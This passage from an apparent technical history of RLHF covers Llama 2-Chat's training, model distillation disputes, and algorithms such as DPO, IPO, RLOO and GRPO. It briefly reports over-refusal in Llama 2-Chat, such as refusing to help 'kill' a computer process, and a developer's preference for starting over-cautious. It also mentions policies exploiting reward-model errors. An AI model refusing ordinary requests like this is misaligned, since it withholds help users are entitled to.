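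ChatGPT prompted Meta to try. In November 2022 the company had released Galactica, a language model for science, and taken it down within days after a public backlash. ChatGPT appeared about two weeks after Galactica's release, and Meta's leaders wanted something like it as soon as possible. Scialom was already preparing a version of Galactica that followed instructions. This was Meta's first project to collect human feedback for RLHF, but the company never released the model.

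Touvron and colleagues admit that many of the team at first preferred to pay people to write example answers, and that reinforcement learning seemed "a somewhat shadowy field" to language researchers. Anthropic's founders were convinced from the start that human feedback was worth the effort, whereas Meta's team came to believe it after seeing ChatGPT's success and their own early results.

Scialom said the papers gave the team the basics and some intuition. But nobody had published whether a chatbot needed 100,000, 1 million or 10 million labels, or how often to retrain the models. He said the team "had to reinvent the wheel" in very little time. On safety, he said on the Super Data Science Podcast's *Llama 2, Toolformer and BLOOM* (2023) that they took a lot of inspiration from OpenAI's and Anthropic's work and added some methods of their own.

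### From example answers to comparisons

Scialom had millions of dollars to spend on labels. He first planned to buy about 100,000 example answers and only a few comparisons, which he included because everyone else was using them. After a few weeks, an evaluation showed that the model's answers were usually better than the ones people had written for it to imitate. He suspected that the labellers were bad, but after reading the answers himself, he concluded that the labellers were fine and the model was good.

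Touvron and colleagues stopped at 27,540 example answers and put more of their effort into comparisons. They explain that a model trained on people's answers also learns from the worst ones, whereas people are more consistent when they choose between two answers.

For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and chose one. The labeller then rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta gave labellers separate instructions for helpfulness and safety. For safety, they tried to provoke a bad answer and picked the safer of the two. Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to pick the more harmful reply, regretted it, and advised other developers to do the opposite. Meta's team knew Anthropic's paper well and may have taken the advice, but picking the safer answer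 is also the obvious way to run the task.

Meta collected the comparisons weekly, for the same reason as Anthropic, in 14 batches that grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. The total was 1,418,091, more than eight times as many as Anthropic had released. As the policy improved, labellers found the two answers harder to tell apart, and the share of pairs they rated as nearly equal rose sharply.

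### Two reward models and a margin

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because helpfulness and harmlessness had conflicted in Anthropic's work. Each started as a copy of the chat model so that both had the same knowledge. Otherwise, a reward model might give high scores to invented facts that it couldn't detect as false.

The loss is the one from InstructGPT with an added margin m:

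loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m).

The margin m is larger when the labeller expressed a stronger preference. In one version, it was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. Suppose a labeller rates an answer significantly better and the reward model scores it 1.0 higher than the alternative. The loss is 0.31 without the margin and −log σ(0), or 0.69, with it. The gap then has to reach 2.0 before the loss falls back to 0.31, so the reward model learns to give clearly different answers scores that are further apart.

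The benefit was small. The table shows how often the helpfulness model picked the answer that labellers had preferred.

| | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small margin (up to 1) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large margin (up to 3) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

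The margin also pushed scores towards the extremes, which can disrupt PPO. The safety model benefited more from an extra training term for telling safe answers from unsafe ones, which raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73% to 90%.

During reinforcement learning, each answer was scored by only one of the two models. The safety model scored it if the team had marked the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15 out of 1; otherwise, the helpfulness model did. When the safety model's score was used, helpfulness couldn't make up for a low one, whereas Sparrow's formula had averaged over many rules, so a well-liked reply could break one and still score well. But the 0.15 threshold caught only 55% of unsafe answers on Meta's test set, so the method relied heavily on the team having marked the right prompts.

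### Rejection sampling, then PPO

Meta trained five successive versions with RLHF. For the first four it used only rejection sampling, which is simpler than PPO. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy is trained to imitate it. DeepMind's GopherCite had picked the best of 64 answers each time it responded to a question. Meta made the selection during training instead, so the finished model didn't have to generate extra answers for each user's question.

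Each version up to the third was trained only on the best answers from the version just before it, and the third was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The team then added the best answers from all earlier versions and reported that this largely fixed the problem.

Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, went through rejection sampling, and the smaller ones trained on its selected answers. For the final version, the team ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model for 200 to 400 rounds. Each round took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a full run took between 18 and 37 hours. Generating answers was at first about 20 times slower than it should have been, because the training software had spread the model's weights over many machines. The team fixed this by gathering the weights on each machine before generation began. Earlier papers gave little help with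 this kind of engineering problem.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Llama 2-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example answers | About 13,000 prompts | None | 27,540 |
| What labellers did | Ranked four to nine answers | Chose between two | Chose between two and rated the difference |
| Reward models | One | One for both goals | One for each goal |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO with original text mixed in | PPO | Rejection sampling, then PPO |
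| KL penalty strength β | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.005 or 0.01, depending on size |

Touvron and colleagues credit most of the parts they borrowed. They take the basic loss from InstructGPT and the PPO stage from the 2020 summarisation paper, and they follow Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI in picking the best of several answers. They cite one of Scialom's academic papers for the next step, training on the picked answers. The margin and the switch between reward models don't appear in either of the two earlier systems.

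Another addition, Ghost Attention, adapts Anthropic's context distillation. Early versions of the chat model stopped following an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few messages. The team attached the instruction to every user message, had the model answer, then deleted the instruction from all but the first message and trained the model on those answers. In a test where people asked about a persona or hobby set at the start, the model without Ghost Attention answered correctly 10% of the time at the fourth turn and never at the sixth. The model with it answered correctly every time up to the twentieth turn.

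### How good was it?

Meta asked people to compare its largest Llama 2-Chat model with the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each pair of answers. Llama 2-Chat won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%, a nearly even result. However, the prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and raters often disagreed. Meta had also placed the same instructions before each prompt for both models, and when it removed them, Llama 2-Chat's win rate rose to 44%.

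Lambert's analysis at the time in Interconnects' *Llama 2* also put the chat models at about ChatGPT's level. Scialom said the two main complaints after the release were that the models were bad at code and too cautious. For instance, they might refuse to help "kill" a computer process because killing is wrong. He preferred to start with too much caution and relax it later.

So a well-funded team with no known RLHF experience matched the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on everyday requests within about eight months of ChatGPT's launch. However, the team had more than published papers to draw on.

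### Other laboratories' comparisons

Before Meta's own comparisons arrived, it trained its reward models on public ones. There were about 1.5 million of these.

| Source | Comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Stack Exchange votes | 1,038,480 |
| OpenAI's summaries | 176,625 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 122,387 |
| Anthropic's harmlessness data | 43,966 |
| Stanford's collection of human preferences | 74,882 |
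| Answers written by the model GPT-J | 33,139 |
| OpenAI's WebGPT | 13,333 |

The team kept the public data in the mix even after it had plenty of its own. It saw no harm in this and hoped the variety would make the reward models harder to exploit. The final safety reward model trained on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so the judgements of Anthropic's crowdworkers helped to train Llama 2. Anthropic had itself trained reward models on OpenAI's comparisons of summaries.

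The public data was useful for getting started but a poor substitute for new labels. Touvron and colleagues tested two publicly available reward models, SteamSHP-XL and one from the Open Assistant project, on Meta's helpfulness comparisons. The models predicted the labellers' choices 53% and 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4, without special training for the task, reached 59%, and Meta's own model reached 63%. The two public models were also much smaller than Meta's, so their training data doesn't explain the whole gap. But labels on one model's answers seem to be of fairly little use for judging another's.

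Code spread in a similar way. OpenAI had released its 2019 training code, and Leandro von Werra's library TRL, later maintained by the AI company Hugging Face, followed the structure of OpenAI's PPO implementation. The group CarperAI built trlX from TRL to handle larger models. Alex Havrilla, who worked on trlX, also made the GPT-J dataset in Meta's mix. Lambert said in an Interconnects interview with CarperAI's Louis Castricato that Castricato had supplied most of the information for Lambert's first blog post on RLHF for Hugging Face.

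These libraries let students and small companies run RLHF without writing PPO themselves. There is no good public evidence that any leading lab's production system derives from them.

### Copying a rival's answers

A developer can also get some of the results of RLHF without using it. If a chatbot has learned from human feedback to answer clearly and refuse politely, another developer can train a model on its answers to do the same, which is a form of distillation. The second developer needs no labellers or reward model. But it inherits the first developer's choices about what counts as a good answer, and it needs more of the chatbot's answers when it wants to improve its own model.

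By 2023 it was common to train open models on the output of other models. Researchers at Berkeley trained Vicuna on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Scialom said that in the months after Llama 2, many open models imitated GPT-4 and became better than Llama 2 at reasoning, mathematics and code. Meta used its own models in the same way. Llama 3's post-training started from answers generated by Llama 2 and included almost none written by people.

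Distillation became a diplomatic dispute when American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of secretly doing it on a huge scale. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers noticed in 2024 that people allegedly connected with the Chinese company DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, as Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported. The White House made a similar accusation in April, and the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

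On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) quotes the agencies' claim that distillation was "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Associated Press (2026) reported that China objected on 9 September.

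The disagreement is partly about which kinds of distillation are legitimate. In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology adviser to President Trump, defended ordinary distillation as a vital part of open innovation and objected only to large-scale, covert copying, as quoted in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). It is also unclear how much the copying contributed to Chinese models' rapid progress. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it part of the reason, a weaker claim than the agencies made.

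Alperovitch's version fits the public evidence better, since DeepSeek has published its own reinforcement learning methods. The accusations provide little evidence about RLHF in particular, because the totals don't show how the exchanges were used. A developer could use sixteen million exchanges to teach a model how Claude talks, writes code or solves problems. A developer could even have a rival's model grade answers, using it as a reward model that another company had paid to train.

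### Labelling firms with several customers

Most laboratories buy human feedback from outside suppliers, often the same ones. OpenAI used Scale AI in 2019 and added Upwork and Lionbridge for its 2020 research on summarization. Anthropic found its first crowdworkers through Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the labelling company Surge AI has since published an account of its work for Anthropic. Google became one of Scale's biggest customers.

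The same freelancer could have labelled for both OpenAI and Anthropic through Upwork. Knowledge of how to manage labellers could also spread through a shared supplier, and Meta's experience suggests this knowledge matters. Touvron and colleagues found that example answers from different vendors led to markedly different models. They also worked closely with their suppliers to have labellers write simple prompts first and harder ones later.

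This shows that a laboratory could learn something useful from its supplier, but not that any laboratory learned RLHF that way. Confidentiality agreements make that less likely, and the outline of the method was already published by the time most of these contracts began.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. Within days, Reuters reported that Google planned to stop using Scale, which it had expected to pay about $200 million that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, though it had started before the deal. Scale replied that it remained independent and would protect its customers' data.

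Google's reaction suggests what laboratories wanted to protect, even if no secret ever leaked. A labelling firm sees the prompts a laboratory cares about, the instructions for judging answers, and often answers from unreleased models. A competitor could use these to work out what the laboratory was trying to fix. Every large developer already had RLHF by 2025, so the secrets they had left were mostly about which answers they asked labellers to reward.

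### What Meta discloses about its Muse models

Meta has become much less open about its own feedback. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* covers Llama 4, from 2025, and lists its sources of training data as public datasets, web crawling, licensing and usage data from Meta's products, but not human labelling. Llama 2, by contrast, used no data from Meta's users.

Wang took charge of a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which also hired from rival labs. On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models. According to Fortune (2026), Meta said that the team had rebuilt its AI systems from the ground up over nine months, and that its reinforcement learning now brought "smooth, predictable gains". Little of Llama 2's training system may therefore have survived. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists Muse Spark's training data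 and methods as undisclosed, apart from a few details such as a penalty for overly long reasoning.

Meta says it turned its safety guidelines into testable principles and trained Muse Spark on the reasons behind them. People write and check the principles. This is closer to Anthropic's Constitutional AI than to the safety comparisons behind Llama 2. The model card for the smaller *Muse Glimmer 30B* describes reinforcement learning with rewards that penalise policy violations and favour helpful answers to legitimate requests. Llama 2's two reward models served the same two purposes, but such rewards could equally come from an AI critic or an automatic check.

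The clearest sign of human feedback in Muse Spark's training is that more than 1,000 doctors contributed data to improve the model's reasoning about health, according to Machine Heart's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark*. The doctors may have written answers, compared them, or both.

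## Simpler algorithms spread by paper, 2023 to 2026

Meta's team learned RLHF largely from papers but still had to do a lot of engineering to make PPO work. From 2023, researchers at Stanford, Google DeepMind, Cohere and DeepSeek published algorithms that leave out parts of PPO. Other developers could adopt these from a paper much more easily, and by the end of 2024 several of the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, were trained with them.

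### Four models at once

A laboratory that trains a chatbot with PPO usually keeps four networks in use at the same time:

- the policy
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model that the KL penalty needs for comparison
- the reward model
- the value model, which estimates how much reward to expect.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, lists two main obstacles to using PPO. One is that PPO is unstable and takes specialist experience to tune. The other is the memory needed to hold four networks. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, so four networks of that size need about 560 gigabytes before the training software stores anything else.

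The reward model can be smaller than the policy, as it was for InstructGPT. But the value model is typically about as large as the policy, according to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The value model's task is also difficult, because the reward model scores only the finished answer and the value model has to predict that score at every token along the way.

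### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on comparisons with only the policy and the reference model. All six authors were at Stanford. They started from the formula for the best possible policy under a KL penalty, which OpenAI's researchers had already given in 2019:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Here y is an answer, π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Z is the sum of π₀ exp(r/β) over every possible answer to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z has far too many terms to compute, so the formula isn't a practical way to train a model.

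The Stanford team turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for any two answers to the same prompt. When the team substituted this expression into Bradley-Terry, Z cancelled:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))).

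Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the reward model. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's actual choice, but training on it changes the policy directly. DPO needs no reinforcement learning, and the policy doesn't have to generate text during training.

For example, with β = 0.1, the policy might have become about 7.4 times as likely as the starting model to write the preferred answer in a pair (a log-ratio of +2) and about 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one (a log-ratio of −1). The gap between the log-ratios is 3, and multiplying by β gives 0.3. The probability is then σ(0.3), or 0.57, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), or 0.55. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

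Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A weight scales the update according to how wrong the policy still is about the pair. In this example the weight is 1 − 0.57, or 0.43, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes confident in the correct order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could cause a model to degenerate.

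The DPO paper also proved that, under mild assumptions, an expression of the form β log(π/π₀) can represent any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant doesn't affect the predicted preferences or the best policy. In theory, then, DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty have the same best policy, but the proof doesn't show that they get equally close to it when comparisons are limited.

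### The original tests

The Stanford team's paper made RLHF unnecessary for many developers, but it relied on data from laboratories that used RLHF. For training, the team used human comparisons that OpenAI had released for summaries and Anthropic had released for dialogue, rather than collecting new ones. The starting model for summaries came from CarperAI, the group behind the trlX library.

On Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, with GPT-4 as the judge. In direct comparisons, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

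In another test, models wrote film reviews, and a classifier's score for how positive they were served as the true reward. DPO got more reward than PPO at the same distance from the starting model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. Both methods have the same objective, so PPO was probably failing to reach the best policy.

The evidence on dialogue was weaker. The team tested a publicly available PPO model but couldn't get it to outperform an untuned one, so they used the best of 128 answers as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO matched or beat it. The largest model in these experiments had 6 billion parameters, and the team left much larger models for future work.

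### DPO against a well-tuned PPO

DPO soon did well on academic benchmarks, while the most successful chatbots still came from companies that used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Tsinghua University, tried to explain this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*

"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" (2024) gives a small counterexample. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the starting model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. The only comparison in the data prefers the first answer to the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the second answer has a probability of z, whatever happens to the third. A policy that writes the third answer 90% of the time and the first 10% therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged the third answer. PPO can't learn this policy, because its KL penalty applies to everything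 the policy writes and the starting model never writes the third answer.

The example is extreme, but DPO also raised the probability of unseen answers in a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23.

PPO then did better than DPO in their tests on real tasks. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. The gap was much larger on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems where each model could write 1,000 programs per problem and submit ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, and a model trained only by imitation solved 15.2%. DPO solved none, and many of its programs were meaningless. Both methods were trained here on whether programs were correct, so the result is weak evidence about learning from human preferences.

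Xu and colleagues also showed that PPO is easy to get wrong. On introductory problems from another programming benchmark, the imitation model's success rate was 38.6%. Their first version of PPO lowered this to 18.0%. The rate rose to 44.4% after they normalised the advantages (how much better each answer did than expected), used much larger batches and slowly updated the reference model to follow the policy. This could explain DPO's early lead in academic comparisons, since many of its rivals may have been badly tuned versions of PPO.

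On more ordinary tasks the difference is small. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five sets of comparisons. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (2.5).

The choice of data mattered much more. The same team used DPO to train a model on each of 14 sets of comparisons, and the average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The starting model scored 56.8, so some sets made it worse. The worst set came from volunteers on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and training on it cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. The best set was UltraFeedback, in which a model had supplied the ratings. Anthropic's comparisons had the highest average among the sets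 from people, at 58.1.

Another problem, seen earlier with Pong, is that DPO normally trains on answers collected in advance, which become less like the policy's own as the policy changes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) tested a version of DPO in which the policy keeps generating new answers and trains on pairs of them. This online DPO did about as well as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek, and both did much better than ordinary DPO. Results were nearly as good when the model generating the answers was updated only occasionally.

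Much of the advantage that researchers had credited to PPO may therefore come from training on fresh answers. Developers could get that benefit with a simple loss, but they would lose some of DPO's convenience because something has to judge the new answers.

### Adoption at Mistral, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Mistral, a French AI company, was among the first to use DPO in a leading model. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company trained Mixtral 8x7B – Instruct by imitation and then with DPO on a "paired feedback dataset". By 22 December 2023, less than seven months after the DPO paper appeared, the model was the highest-rated open model on Chatbot Arena. It had 1121 points, compared with 1117 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1077 for the largest Llama 2-Chat.

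The Mixtral paper cites the DPO paper for the method, but none of Mixtral's 26 authors co-wrote the DPO paper. Mixtral's pretrained model was also better than Llama 2's, so the rating doesn't show how much DPO contributed. Mistral didn't disclose who or what judged the pairs.

DeepSeek also used DPO in its first chat models, which it released in late 2023, before it developed an algorithm of its own.

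Meta switched from PPO to DPO for Llama 3. It collected new human comparisons in each of six rounds of post-training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and ran DPO mainly on the latest batches. This limited the problem of outdated answers, much as the weekly batches for Llama 2 had. Meta already had its own labelling operation, so it could change the algorithm and keep the rest of the process.

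The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba used DPO in two stages to train its Qwen2 models. The first stage used a fixed set of comparisons. In the second, the model being trained generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on that pair. Alibaba used the reward model only to choose training examples, although DPO was designed to make one unnecessary. It called the whole process RLHF, though neither stage used a reinforcement learning algorithm like PPO.

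For the next generation, Alibaba used DPO on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Alibaba used answers that passed the checks as the preferred examples and answers that failed as the rejected ones. It built about 150,000 pairs this way and had both people and automatic systems review them.

Both Qwen reports cite the Stanford paper for DPO. There is no sign that any of the paper's six authors joined Mistral, Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek before these models appeared, so DPO almost certainly reached all four companies through publication. This is more plausible for DPO than for PPO, which has many details to settle, because a programmer can write the DPO loss in a few lines and needs no new training infrastructure.

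DPO was still in use in 2026. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an AI research agent that its developers trained with DPO instead of reinforcement learning, which was too expensive because it requires the agent to keep running long searches during training.

### IPO and a limit on the gap

A group at Google DeepMind examined DPO's theory for weaknesses and published an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), in October 2023. DPO relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each answer has its own score. IPO "generalizes this framework without the pointwise-reward assumption", according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

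The practical difference is easiest to see in the loss. If A is the preferred answer, IPO uses

loss = [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) − 1/(2β)]².

With β = 0.1, the target for the gap between the two log-ratios is 5. The pair in the earlier example had a gap of 3, so its loss is 4. The loss falls to zero at a gap of 5 and rises beyond it.

DPO has no such target. Its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so if the data contains only one judgement of a pair, training can keep widening the gap. This treats a single labeller's choice as a preference that everyone shares, and the policy can move far from its starting point to fit it.

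IPO fixes a flaw in the theory behind DPO, but it isn't clear how much it helps in practice. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models with both methods to solve school mathematics problems. IPO scored 52.2% to DPO's 49.1% with 1.5 billion parameters, but 81.4% to DPO's 83.9% with 7 billion.

Researchers have proposed many other variants of DPO. Li tested 19 of them against the original on the smaller model, with five runs each. None was better by a statistically significant margin, and only SimPO, which drops the reference model, was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But SimPO came first with the 7-billion-parameter model. These scores partly measure formatting, because an answer counted only if it followed the expected layout. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the five methods Li compared scored within about half a point of each other.

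IPO reached researchers working on other companies' models. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) tested it on an Alibaba chat model, together with a new training technique. Alibaba later used that technique for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, but with DPO instead of IPO.

### Cohere returns to an algorithm from 1992

Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere kept reinforcement learning but asked which parts of PPO are necessary for training language models. They argue that PPO solves a problem that language models mostly don't have. PPO's inventors designed it for agents that start out acting at random, where one bad update can ruin the policy. A pretrained model already assigns most of its probability to a few sensible next words, so its updates are much less erratic.

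The 2024 paper "Back to Basics" removed PPO's parts one at a time. The limit on how far a word's probability can move, which had made a large difference on Schulman's robotics tasks, took effect less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it did no noticeable harm. A simpler policy-gradient method beat PPO's win rate by 3.2 to 20.3 percentage points, depending on the model and data.

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is simpler still. It treats the whole answer as a single action:

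change in the policy ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log π(y).

R is the penalised reward for answer y, and b is a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. As in PPO, training makes answers with rewards above the baseline more likely. But PPO trains a value model to supply the baseline, while REINFORCE can use a running average of past rewards.

Cohere's team got the best results from a version called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which another group had introduced in 2019. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average reward of the others. If four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1, the first has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3, while the second has a baseline of 2/3 and an advantage of −2/3. RLOO beat PPO and DPO on both OpenAI's summaries and Anthropic's dialogues.

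Xu and colleagues at Tsinghua found that PPO beat every alternative they tested, but they didn't test REINFORCE, so their result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one. Both teams found that a method that learns from the policy's latest answers did better than ordinary DPO. Cohere's researchers used the public models Llama and Pythia, so the paper shows what they recommended, not how the company trained its commercial models.

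### Two readers of the 2017 draft

Christiano and colleagues thank Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin, among others, for reading drafts of the 2017 paper. Piot later co-wrote the IPO paper at Google DeepMind, and *Back to Basics* lists Pietquin as a Cohere employee. They are a weak personal link between the 2017 project and the two companies, because the acknowledgement mentions only that they read drafts and doesn't give their employers.

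The 2017 paper cites a 2016 paper that Piot and Pietquin wrote with Layla El Asri and others as earlier research on learning from human ratings or rankings. Piot and Pietquin were therefore already working on the subject before they read the 2017 draft.

Julia Kreutzer, who co-wrote Cohere's *Back to Basics*, had earlier done research on machine translation that OpenAI's 2019 team and the Darmstadt group cited. *Back to Basics* cites Kreutzer's 2017 work, among other sources, for treating a whole answer as one action. Cohere's return to REINFORCE therefore drew a good deal on translation research that had developed alongside OpenAI's work.

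### GRPO replaces the value model with a group of answers

DeepSeek published its own solution in February 2024, the same month as Cohere's paper. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, keeps PPO's limited updates but drops the value model. It works like this:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question.
2. A reward model or an automatic check scores each answer.
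3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are.
4. Every token in an answer gets the resulting number as its advantage, and the policy changes as it would under PPO.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The policy becomes more likely to produce the first and last answers and less likely to produce the other two.

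The method also works with scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. If the model scores four answers 1.2, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2, the mean is 0.7, the standard deviation is about 0.35, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Only differences within the group matter, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward model has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that comparing answers within a group matches the way reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question.

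DeepSeek's first experiment with GRPO used a reward model trained on labels that came from checking whether answers were correct. Nobody compared answers, so the experiment wasn't RLHF. The policy wrote 64 answers to each of about 144,000 mathematics questions. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model solved 51.7% of MATH, a set of competition problems, which was better than any open model of up to 70 billion parameters at the time.

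The DeepSeek team also tried retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, mixed with 10% of the older data, to keep the reward model current as the policy changed.

The savings depend on where the reward comes from.

| Method | Networks in use during training | Does the policy write new answers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Policy, reference, reward and value models | Yes |
| REINFORCE, RLOO or GRPO with a reward model | Policy, reference and reward models | Yes |
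| GRPO with an automatic check | Policy and reference model | Yes |
| DPO or IPO | Policy and reference model | No |

Lambert notes that GRPO usually needs far more answers per prompt than PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the rest of its group. Generating those answers takes time, so the extra computation partly offsets GRPO's memory savings.

### From human preferences to answer keys

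DeepSeek then used GRPO for its general models V2 and V3, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In training V3 on open-ended questions, where no check can settle which answer is best, DeepSeek used the model's own votes on answers as some of the feedback.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The company made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by running GRPO on a pretrained model without first training it to imitate example answers. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

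DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a policy can exploit their errors, as OpenAI's over-trained summariser had. An answer key is much harder to exploit, but most chatbot requests don't have one. DeepSeek acknowledged that it hadn't solved the problem for tasks without a reliable check.

Training on verifiable rewards has also weakened the case for the KL penalty. The penalty partly makes up for a reward model's unreliability on unusual text, and a check of the final answer doesn't have that weakness. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools while solving mathematics problems, leaves the penalty out, as does Li. Without the penalty, GRPO with an automatic check doesn't need a reference model either.

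Other developers took up GRPO quickly. Meta researchers used it in 2025 for SWE-RL, which trains a model to repair software by rewarding patches similar to those programmers had accepted. The model solved 41.0% of the problems in a human-verified version of the benchmark SWE-bench, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). This was the best result for a medium-sized model at the time. By October 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical overview, presented both GRPO and DPO as standard procedures.

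### Flaws in the formula and attempts to fix them

GRPO's formula has some odd effects. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question. If only one answer in 64 is right, dividing by the small standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of about 7.9, compared with 1 when half are right. The original version also averages the update over the length of each answer. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one, which may encourage long wrong answers.

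Lambert cites two revisions of GRPO, both from Chinese companies. DAPO, which ByteDance developed with Tsinghua University, skips questions on which all the answers get the same reward. GSPO, from Alibaba's Qwen team, limits how much the probability of a whole answer can change instead of limiting each token separately. By 2025, GRPO had spread from DeepSeek to two of its competitors, which were publishing improvements to it.

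There is little independent evidence on the revisions. In Li's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a plain version of GRPO scored 58.0%, the best of all the methods. GSPO scored 39.6%, and a third revision, CISPO, scored 5.2%. But Li sampled just four answers per question, and a result as bad as CISPO's is more likely to reflect unsuitable settings than a useless method. Li also didn't test any version of GRPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, where the ranking of the other methods changed completely.

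### What share still comes from people?

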